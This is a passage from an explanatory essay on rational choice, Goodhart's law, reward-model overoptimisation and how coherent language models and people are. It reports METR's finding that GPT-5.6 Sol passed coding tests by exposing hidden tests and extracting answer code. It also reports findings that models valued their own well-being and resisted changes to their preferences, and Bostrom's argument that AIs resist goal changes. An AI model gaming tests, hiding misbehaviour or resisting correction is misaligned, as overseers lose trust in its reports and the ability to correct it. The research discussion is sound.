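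Correcting a probability may not change anyone's treatment. If a hospital treats every patient whose probability of illness is above 0.1, correcting a patient's probability from 0.32 to 0.30 doesn't change the decision to treat her. If it were corrected from 0.11 to 0.09, she would go untreated, but whether she is better off depends on whether she is ill.

Maximising expected utility also doesn't guarantee a good outcome in a single case, since an operation with the higher expected utility can still kill the patient. Over many patients, the average result tends towards the expected one if the probabilities match how often the operation succeeds. If they don't match, more cases won't help unless someone uses the results to revise the probabilities.

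The theorems are even less help when a decision affects several people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two travellers who both like Cardiff most and Amsterdam least, and whose preferences put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. One may long to visit Cardiff, while the other merely thinks it the best of three poor options. They would make identical choices among lotteries over these cities, so those choices don't show who should get the only ticket to Cardiff. A hospital with one free bed and two patients has the same problem. However carefully it measures each patient's preferences, somebody still has to decide how one patient's gain compares with the other's.

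## How the goal a system is given limits what better reasoning achieves

The axioms of rational choice don't specify a goal, so a hospital's software could satisfy them perfectly whether it pursued good years of life, early discharge or as many knee operations as possible. If its goal is far enough from what patients want, better reasoning can leave them worse off.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

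The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739 that reason cannot supply goals. For example, someone who believes that the bakery closes at five will hurry only if she wants bread. Hume thought that reason finds the means to whatever people want. In his view, someone who would let the world perish to avoid a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning.

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that an artificial mind with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal", meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the thesis covers systems that are accurate as well as coherent. He gives the example of a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the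 Philippines. Making the machine more intelligent would improve its counting but would not give it a reason to stop.

Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build, and he expects a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, to be easier to make than one with human values. The thesis includes no estimate of how often real systems will have bad goals.

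### Could a goal be irrational in itself?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that some preferences are irrational however well a person reasons from them. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains normally, except for pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), people like to think that intelligence brings wisdom and benevolence because they see intelligent humans as wise and benevolent.

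Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning, so he may be irrational without being unintelligent. But his preferences are inconsistent over time, which does count against him. Suppose he has an appointment on Wednesday for a filling with anaesthetic, and his dentist charges a penny for each change. On Monday he doesn't mind the prospect of pain on Tuesday, so he pays a penny to have the filling then, without anaesthetic. On Tuesday he does mind the pain, so he pays another penny to change back. Unless he looks ahead, he ends up with his original appointment and twopence less. The dentist couldn't exploit a man in this way if he didn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while feeling it, although that man's goal would be stranger.

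A good enough reasoner would not necessarily discover what is truly valuable and then want it, as another objection claims. Hume would deny that a discovery could create a desire by itself, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that. Even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at finding means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without any grasp of whether chess is worth playing. Or the machine might understand the moral facts but have another desire strong enough to override the motivation they provide.

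These replies depend on Bostrom's narrow meaning of intelligence. Someone can still believe that full rationality includes caring about the right things, but they can't use the axioms or a record of accurate predictions to tell whether a machine is rational in that sense.

### When a measure becomes a target

Decision systems are more often given a proxy that nearly matches what people want than a goal that is plainly useless. Some health programmes, for example, have used patients' medical costs as a measure of their medical needs, and a bail algorithm that predicts missed court dates leaves out other things a judge cares about.

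The resulting problem is usually called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces its modern form to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The law doesn't specify how much worse the measure becomes, which depends on why the measure and the goal differ.

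Suppose a farmer wants the wheat variety with the highest yield. The varieties' true yields follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare. She grows each variety on one small plot, where differences in soil add an independent error to each measurement. The errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. She picks the variety with the highest measured yield.

| Varieties tried | Winner's measured lead over the average | Winner's expected true lead |
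| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.18 tonnes | 1.09 tonnes |
| 1,000 | 4.58 tonnes | 2.29 tonnes |

The winner is partly a good variety and partly one that landed on good soil. The formula for the split is

expected true lead = measured lead × variance of true yields / (variance of true yields + variance of errors).

Here the two variances are equal, so on average half of a variety's lead in the trial is real. The farmer therefore gets less, on average, than the trial showed, but she still gains by trying more varieties.

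That depends on the records containing no very large errors. Suppose the average yield is 8 tonnes, and one record in 500 also has a misplaced decimal point that turns 8.1 into 81. With 10 varieties, there is a 2% chance of such a record, and the farmer's expected gain is about 1.07 tonnes. With 1,000 varieties, the chance is 86%. Since she picks a variety with a mistyped record whenever there is one, her expected gain drops to about 0.6 tonnes, less than in the smaller trial.

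Even an accurately measured proxy can fail because it leaves something out. Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide between maths and reading. The value to pupils of x hours of maths and y hours of reading is √x + √y, so each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. The school's inspectors look only at maths.

| Hours of maths (the proxy) | Hours of reading | True value |
| --- | --- | --- |
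| 25 | 75 | 13.66 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 75 | 25 | 13.66 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 |

If the school starts with 25 hours of maths, adding a few more to please the inspectors also helps the pupils, who were getting too little. Beyond 50 hours, pupils lose more from each hour taken from reading than they gain from the extra hour of maths. At 75 hours they are no better off than at the start, and at 100 they have lost more than a quarter of the original value, although the inspectors have seen improvement throughout. Pupils therefore do better under a half-hearted headteacher who stops at 50 hours than under a determined one who continues to 100.

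### How much harm an omission can do

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the school example. In its model, people want more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A machine is given an objective that counts only some of these features, and it keeps raising its score on that objective as far as it can. If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible level (in the school, no reading at all), because the machine could always use whatever remained of it to get more of a feature that counts.

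Their stronger theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition: the value that each feature adds per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the feature grows. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough to bring welfare below that level. The school doesn't meet the second condition, because reading can't fall below zero hours and the pupils always keep a value of 10. A family's finances can fall much further, because the family can go into debt.

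Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also model a service that ranks videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, all of which compete for users' limited attention. Total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four the ranking rewarded. The theorem describes the eventual result but not when the harm begins. It also assumes a fixed objective that leaves out at least one feature completely.

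*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies objectives that score a machine only on outcomes, regardless of how it brought them about. One example is a program that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages. If the program acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted, and the grid would run much as it does now. A far more capable program might find drastic ways to raise its score, such as disconnecting the customers whose lines often fail.

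One mathematical model assumes that most possible outcomes are nearly worthless and that the present world is much better. In this model, a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective provably tends to do worse than one acting at random, unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Limiting the machine's capability by the right amount avoids this catastrophe and still produces something valuable, as in the example of stopping at 50 hours of maths. The proofs apply to a machine that finds the best plan for its objective, which real systems only approximate.

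### Language models that chase a learned score

Engineers train many chatbots on a learned proxy for human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Engineers then adjust the chatbot until it gets high scores from the reward model. Gao and colleagues measured how far this can go before the answers get worse.

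Collecting enough human opinions would have been expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels. In one experiment, a language model wrote n answers to each question, and a small reward model picked the one it scored highest, much as the farmer picks her wheat. As n grew, the small model's scores for the winning answers kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. The large model's scores fitted the formula

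score = d × (α − β × d),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the entire gain has gone. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. When they trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers directly, its scores rose and fell in a similar way.

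Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the small reward model had learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its examples, it may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers much longer than anyone wants. Well-behaved random errors can't explain the fall, since they only make gains smaller than expected. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A larger language model did not noticeably worsen the overoptimisation, although the team tried only two sizes.

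Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, reports the same rise and fall in quality for these methods, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

### Consistent preferences that nobody chose

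Language models can also acquire preferences that no engineer intended. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders and estimated a utility for each outcome from the choices.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the expected utility of its results than in smaller models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

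Some of these coherent preferences were alarming. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their preferences had changed. But they tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force, so greater coherence did not always come with worse goals.

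Choosing between two sentences is very different from deciding about lives. The ten-to-one ratio comes from curves fitted to many such choices, and the model may answer no if someone asks it directly whether it favours one country's people. The researchers also didn't measure harm to anyone. Andrews cites the work for the more limited point that coherence doesn't guarantee good goals.

### Passing the test without doing the task

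In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a clear case of a proxy failing when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR uses the results to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

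GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes passed a task without doing it. In one case it included code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests METR would use to grade its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which put the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

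METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, though it believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

METR wanted working programs, but its test rewarded programs that passed. A weaker model might not have found the hidden tests, so its score would have been a better measure of its programming ability. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught the model misbehaving so openly. It would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The number of incidents a company detects is also a proxy for how a model behaves, and training that lowers it could make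 the model either more honest or better at hiding its misbehavior.

### Learning the objective from people

To avoid the problems that a fixed objective may cause, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others have proposed machines that start out uncertain about what people want and treat people's choices and corrections as evidence of what they want.

Asking the user before acting can raise a program's expected utility when the program is uncertain whether a plan is good for her. Suppose a program gives a plan an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the program asks her first and she approves the plan only if it is good, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the program were certain that the plan was good, asking would not raise the expected value.

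The benefit of asking depends on how well she judges. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, for good and bad plans alike, asking is worth 8 − 12e. That is better than acting at once only if she is wrong less than a third of the time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular correction can help even if every objective is incomplete. At each review, the person picks the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and the machine pursues those until the next review. In the school, she would ask for more maths until it reached 50 hours and then stop. For this to work, the machine must not waste resources it takes from other features, change things too fast or obstruct her when she updates the objective. If it could move 75 hours of lessons between reviews, it might remove all reading from the timetable before she could correct it.

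The paper also considers forbidding the machine from affecting anything its objective omits. It would then have to avoid disturbing a large and mostly unknown set of things. In the school, where every extra hour of maths is taken from reading, the rule would prevent any change.

Chatbot developers can apply the same idea by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that spreading the same amount of optimisation over k rounds of retraining improves the result by an amount proportional to log k. Going from two rounds to four therefore helps only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

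Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much the number of comparisons matters. In their theory, the largest achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is a limit on how far the optimised model may depart from the original, equal to the square of Gao's d. Raising K much above log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation. They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted the results closely, though for the smallest reward models a formula using log M without the square root did almost as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), using 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The farmer's returns diminish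 in much the same way, since testing 100 times as many varieties only about doubled her gain. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the formula with human judges.

Engineers can also account for some uncertainty by training several reward models and treating answers cautiously when the models' scores differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), another survey, describes this as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation. The method can't detect an error that all the reward models share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

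Some shared mistakes come from the people themselves. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Their experiments couldn't reveal this kind of failure because they treated the large reward model's scores as correct by definition. People's choices can also be inconsistent. A patient who accepts an operation when told that 90% of patients survive, but refuses it when told that 10% die, hasn't shown a single preference that the machine could learn. A chess player who loses may have played badly or may have lost on purpose. The moves alone don't show which, so the machine also needs some assumption about how people make mistakes.

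When people disagree, somebody also has to decide whose preferences the machine should learn. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match preferences that they attributed to a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, including in situations that were not in its training. But choosing an assembly over, say, the model's users or the company that built it is a political decision.

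The machine must also keep learning what its user wants. Bostrom argues that a system with a settled final goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because it will achieve less of it if it later pursues another. Uncertainty about the goal weakens this reason, but learning reduces uncertainty. Suppose the program that asked its user about the plan becomes 99% sure that such plans are good, and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. It now calculates that acting at once is worth 9.7 and asking first is worth about 9.4, so it stops asking. She is better off if the 99% is accurate, but if the program has misunderstood what she wants, it no longer consults the person who could have corrected it.

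## Whether more coherent people and language models do better

A coherent system can be wrong or pursue a bad goal, but more coherent people and models might still do better on the whole. To test this, researchers have to measure how coherent each person or model is and, separately, how well each one does. Studies comparing the two for household wealth, medical knowledge and stock forecasts have had conflicting results.

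### A shopper who contradicts herself

Economists often test whether people's preferences are coherent by watching what they buy when prices change. Suppose a shopper has £12 a week to spend on apples and bread.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | What she buys for £12 | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £1 | £2 | 6 loaves | £9 |
| 2 | £2 | £1 | 5 apples, 2 loaves | £6 |

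In week 1 she could have bought the mixed basket and kept £3, so her choice shows that she prefers six loaves. In week 2 she could have bought six loaves and kept £6, but she chose the mixed basket. If she always prefers more food to less, no utility function is consistent with both choices.

Contradictions can also run through longer chains of purchases. A shopper fails the revealed-preference test if her choices show, directly or through a chain, that she prefers basket A to basket B, yet she bought B when A cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices pass this test if and only if they maximise some utility function in which more is better.

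Most people fail at least slightly, so Afriat also devised the critical cost efficiency index to measure how badly they fail. It is the largest fraction of the shopper's budget, applied to every week, at which the contradictions disappear. With a little less than £9 in week 1, she could not have afforded the mixed basket, so buying loaves would no longer reveal a preference for them. Removing the contradiction through week 2 would require halving her budget. The index uses the smallest cut that works, so hers is 9/12, or 0.75. A shopper whose choices all fit one utility function has an index of 1.

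The index can miss some failures of the test. If the shopper had bought four apples and four loaves in week 1, that basket would also have cost exactly £12 in week 2. She would still fail the test, because the mixed basket was cheaper in week 1. But cutting her week 2 budget by a penny would remove the contradiction, so her index would be 1. Andrews proves that such ties almost never arise if the examiner draws prices at random.

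The score also depends on which budgets a shopper faces. If prices stay the same and only her income rises, her choices cannot contradict each other, whatever she buys, as long as she spends it all. A shopper who spends all her money on apples at any price scores a perfect 1, even though eating only apples is a poor diet.

### Consistent choosers and household wealth

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used this kind of test in a large experiment and compared the results with people's wealth. In each of 25 rounds, a computer drew a budget at random and a person divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth.

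Something else could explain both the consistency and the wealth. Choi and colleagues found that people with high incomes and more education were more consistent, as were men and younger people. But the link with wealth held when they compared people with similar current incomes, education and family structures. It changed little when they also allowed for past income, risk tolerance and personality test results. The controls listed in the abstract don't include a direct measure of intelligence, and intelligence might help people both manage money and divide tokens consistently. Wealth could also affect consistency, since people with savings get more practice at dividing money between accounts. Choi and colleagues did not test whether making people more consistent would make them richer.

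*Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) covered a wider range of skills and outcomes. It combined seven tasks into a single index of competence. Some tasks test coherence, such as whether people change their answer when a question is reworded. Others test different skills, such as whether people can abandon a failing plan after spending money on it.

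They compared the index with people's reports of bad outcomes that could result from poor decisions, some as serious as bankruptcy. According to UBC Sauder's guide to the test, *Adult – Decision Making Competence*, scores on the index had a correlation of 0.29 with better outcomes. A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none. Differences in scores therefore statistically account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

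A shared cause could produce a correlation of this size. If intelligence had a correlation of 0.54 with both competence and outcomes, and competence and outcomes did not affect each other, the correlation between them would be 0.54 × 0.54, or about 0.29. A correlation of 0.54 would be high for intelligence and events such as bankruptcy, so intelligence alone may not be enough, but income and education could also contribute. Researchers can adjust for these influences only as well as they can measure them. *Decision-making competence: More than intelligence?* suggests that the competence tasks may also reflect motivation, control of emotions and experience.

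The measures are also limited because the tasks were hypothetical and people reported their own outcomes, as *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* explains. The index mixes coherence with other skills, so its correlation with outcomes doesn't show how much coherence contributes.

### Looking for the cost of incoherence

Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that incoherence harms people, and found very little. One search covered preference reversals, such as preferring lottery ticket A to ticket B but pricing A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell someone with these preferences B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, which leaves them $2 poorer. The search found 1,036 articles, but only four tested whether people lost money this way. In one of the four, the share of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after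 nine rounds of such trades.

Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases in which incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, but the team thought only one deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events together were more likely than one of them alone. An earlier experiment had found a similar result with real payoffs.

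Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2011) found a case in which less coherent people did better. They gave more than 800 people 72 choice problems. Those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk, income and success at school.

Hardly anyone had looked for such costs, though. A search for terms such as "money pump" and "preference reversal" could also have missed a study like Choi and colleagues', which measured a different kind of inconsistency and compared it with wealth rather than trying to exploit it.

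### Economists and prostate cancer

Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared coherence with accuracy directly in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*. At the annual meeting of the American Economic Association, they interviewed 133 men, nearly all economists, about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

The interviewer said that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive, and that 2.5% have prostate cancer. He then asked for two probabilities: that a man who tests positive has cancer, and that a man with cancer tests positive. By Bayes' rule,

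P(cancer given positive) / P(positive given cancer) = P(cancer) / P(positive) = 2.5% / 5% = 1/2.

A man who answered 30% to the first question should therefore have answered 60% to the second. Answers of 10% and 20% would also satisfy the rule, so he could satisfy it without knowing anything about the test. To measure accuracy, the researchers asked for an American man's lifetime chances of being diagnosed with prostate cancer and of dying from it. Published estimates were 17.7% and 2.8%.

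There was almost no correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy (−0.04). Twenty-four men obeyed Bayes' rule exactly, including the two least accurate in the sample. On average, the 24 men's estimates were off by a factor of about 3.5, compared with about 2.5 for everyone else, though chance could explain the difference.

With 125 usable pairs of scores, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.22 and 0.13. The study therefore counts against a strong link between coherence and accuracy, but not against a weak one. It also tested coherence and accuracy with different questions. A man could work out the coherence answers from numbers he had just heard, but he had to know something about prostate cancer to give accurate answers to the other questions. The sample may also have hidden a link, because economists have similar amounts of education and practice with numbers.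 If coherent people do better mainly because of their education, the link would barely show up among people at an economics conference.

More accurate beliefs might not have changed what the men did. Berg and colleagues found that advice from doctors and relatives had more to do with who took the test than beliefs about the risks did. Only about a third of the men said they had weighed the pros and cons.

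### Language models that reason before they answer

Researchers can run the same tests on language models thousands of times. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to divide in problems about risk, time, food and other people's welfare. Its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than people's in similar experiments. But the problems had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left limited room for contradiction. The index also does not measure whether the choices were good, so a high score is not a reason to trust GPT-3.5 with people's savings.

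Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparks of Rationality* that language models that wrote out their reasoning before answering obeyed the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms more often, across model families and sizes.

The more detailed results come from one small model, Qwen3-4B. When it reasoned first, it chose between a sure sum and a gamble almost entirely by expected value, the prize multiplied by the probability of winning it. By that rule, a 10% chance of $100 is better than a certain $5. But maximising expected value is only one way to be coherent. Someone who needs the $5 for her bus fare home can refuse the gamble without breaking any axiom, and a model that recommended the gamble to everyone would give her bad advice.

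Emotional prompts greatly changed how often Qwen3-4B chose a gamble over a sure sum. In people, fear tends to reduce risk-taking and anger tends to increase it. When a prompt asked the model to act as if it were mildly afraid, it never gambled. When the prompt was about anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less on average than the sure sum. Directly altering the model's internal activity had smaller effects that were more like those in people, but less reliable. Neither method much reduced the model's compliance with the axioms. A model like this could advise a frightened patient against surgery every time while its answers remained consistent with one another.

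Consistent choices can also conflict with a model's own forecasts. Andrews cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models state do not fully explain their decisions. He also cites Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), who found substantial incoherence in models' preferences under stress tests. Researchers therefore still dispute how far large models have the consistent values that Mazeika and colleagues reported.

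### Fifteen models and the next day's stock returns

None of these tests compared coherence with results. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) did so in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, using 15 models that forecast stock returns. In each of 100 cases, a model saw a stock's daily returns for the past 60 days, without the company's name, and gave the probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range. The four ranges were a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. The researchers also asked about every combination of these, such as "any rise", which made 14 questions, each asked in a separate conversation.

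The researchers measured accuracy by squared error and incoherence by Andrews's measure, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. In one case, a model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000 and a small rise 0.3833, but gave "a small fall or a small rise" 0.8167. A bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake by betting equal amounts on all three.

Hypothetical forecasters help show what the scores mean. The expected errors in the second and third rows assume that returns follow a bell curve, with the same variability as over the past 60 days.

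| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers 50% to every question | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gives each of the four ranges 25% | 0 | 0.214 |
| Knows the true probabilities | 0 | 0.205 |
| The 15 models | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 |

The guaranteed loss of the most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was about a hundredth that of the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, partly because most of the error comes from randomness in the market that no forecaster can remove. Some models could score below 0.205 because real returns don't follow the bell curve exactly.

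Even so, the more coherent models were generally more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. But a program that gave each range a 25% probability for every stock would be perfectly coherent and about as inaccurate as the worst of the 15 models.

Part of the correlation follows from arithmetic. The true probabilities are coherent, so answers far from every coherent set must also be far from the truth. On average across cases, at least one of Mistral's 14 answers must have been wrong by about 20 percentage points. That alone adds about 0.003 to its squared error, or about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. By the same reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B has little to gain from more coherence, because moving its answers by about a fifth of a percentage point would usually make them coherent.

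The accuracy scores may also be unreliable for some models. The forecasts covered days between August and December 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-OSS-120B before then, but several of the other models were trained on text written later, which may have included the market's results. Because a model that had memorised the results would be perfectly accurate and coherent, such leaks could make the link between coherence and accuracy look stronger than it is.

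### A cup of coffee and a phone battery

The wording of a question can also change how coherent a model is. Andrews and Sarkar tested this on GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of their models, by adding remarks that had nothing to do with the stock, such as that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that her phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks made the forecasts less coherent, and some increased the guaranteed loss by a factor of ten. Coherence fell most when the user said that her gut feeling was a probability of about 70%, or that she felt optimistic.

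Help with the task also had mixed effects on coherence. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its forecasts more coherent. But telling it to count those returns itself, use the proportions as a starting point and then apply its judgment made them much less coherent, possibly because it counted or adjusted differently in each conversation. Adding a news headline about the company also made the forecasts less coherent. A headline might still make a forecast more accurate, but the researchers didn't report how any of these changes affected accuracy.

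When the researchers repeated their questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time, so random variation was not the main problem and averaging the answers helped only a little. Asking all 14 questions at once removed almost all the incoherence. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern in questions about politics, technology and other current events. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, three models gave incoherent answers more than half the time in nearly every test. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for its smaller Gemma 4.

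Most people ask one question at a time, so they don't get the benefit. A patient might ask about her chance of returning to hospital within 30 days, while her son asks about 90 days in another conversation and gets a lower figure. Neither will notice the contradiction unless they compare their answers.

### Cause, effect or general ability

More coherent models might be more accurate because coherence helps them, because accurate forecasts tend to agree with one another, or because abler models are better at both. For one shared ability to produce the correlation of 0.91 by itself, it would need a correlation of about 0.96 with both coherence and accuracy. That would be implausible for people but less so for models, since more computing power and better data often improve many skills at once. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues,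 2025) gave models tests from psychology, economics and other fields, and found that larger models generally scored higher.

Researchers can better isolate a cause by changing only one thing about a model. Filbry and colleagues did this by testing how models updated their beliefs with reasoning switched on and off. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt gave it every probability it needed. In another, it had to guess an animal in a game of Twenty Questions.

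Without reasoning, all five models tested strayed far from Bayes' rule and chose less useful experiments and questions. By the end, a program that applied Bayes' rule exactly put at least 30 percentage points more probability on the right answer than any of the models. With reasoning, the gap narrowed for every model that had the option, and Gemma 4 matched the exact program on the protein task.

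A harder version of that task had no exact formula, so solving it required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but without a way to run one, it sometimes produced made-up results. When the researchers let it write and run code, it did as well as the Bayesian program.

Reasoning made the models more coherent and more successful, but it probably also improved their arithmetic and their choice of questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. The protein task also favours coherence because the prompt supplies the correct probabilities, so a model that follows Bayes' rule will reach the best answer the evidence allows. A doctor with a real patient has to estimate the probabilities first.

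### Training for coherence

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' forecasts of related events fit together, for example whether the probabilities that something will and won't happen add up to 1. Andrews reports that it found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent models made more accurate forecasts. Training experiments can show whether improving consistency also improves accuracy, or the reverse. In the clearest result so far, Chandak and colleagues (2025) later rewarded a model only for forecasting events correctly, and according to Andrews, its forecasts also became more consistent on the same tests.

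A model that learns the true probability of each event will also have coherent probabilities, so coherence and accuracy can be correlated even if coherence does not make the model more accurate.

However, some evidence suggests that coherence helps. Andrews cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who trained models to imitate the predictions of a program that followed Bayes' rule. The models got better at reasoning about probabilities, including in tasks they had not trained on. But by imitating the program's predictions, they also learned what a good answer looked like, not just how to be consistent.

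Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) came closer to training for coherence alone. They took a model that predicts how quantities change over time and trained it on artificial purchases that passed the revealed-preference test. It became substantially better at predicting what consumers would buy. The training may have helped because real shoppers are also fairly consistent. It would help less with predicting people who choose at random.

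Andrews suggests using guaranteed losses directly as a penalty during training. Engineers could then correct a model's forecasts of events years away without waiting for the results. Andrews and Sarkar have already measured the coherence of forecasts for single days two, five and ten years ahead. But a model could avoid the penalty by assigning a 25% probability to every range of returns, so engineers would still need to reward it for accuracy wherever results are available.

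People can also learn to decide more consistently. *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* cites a study by Jacobson and colleagues (2012), which found that lessons on decision-making improved high-school students' competence. To find out whether such lessons make people better off, researchers would have to assign students to them at random and follow both groups long enough to compare how many in each end up in debt.

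## Contests of prediction between formulas, models and experts

Prediction contests check a person's answers against what happened, rather than against that person's other answers as coherence tests do. Researchers take a set of cases, such as prisoners about to be paroled, and ask experts to predict how each will turn out. A clerk or a computer applies a fixed formula to the same cases, and the researchers later check whether the experts or the formula was right more often.

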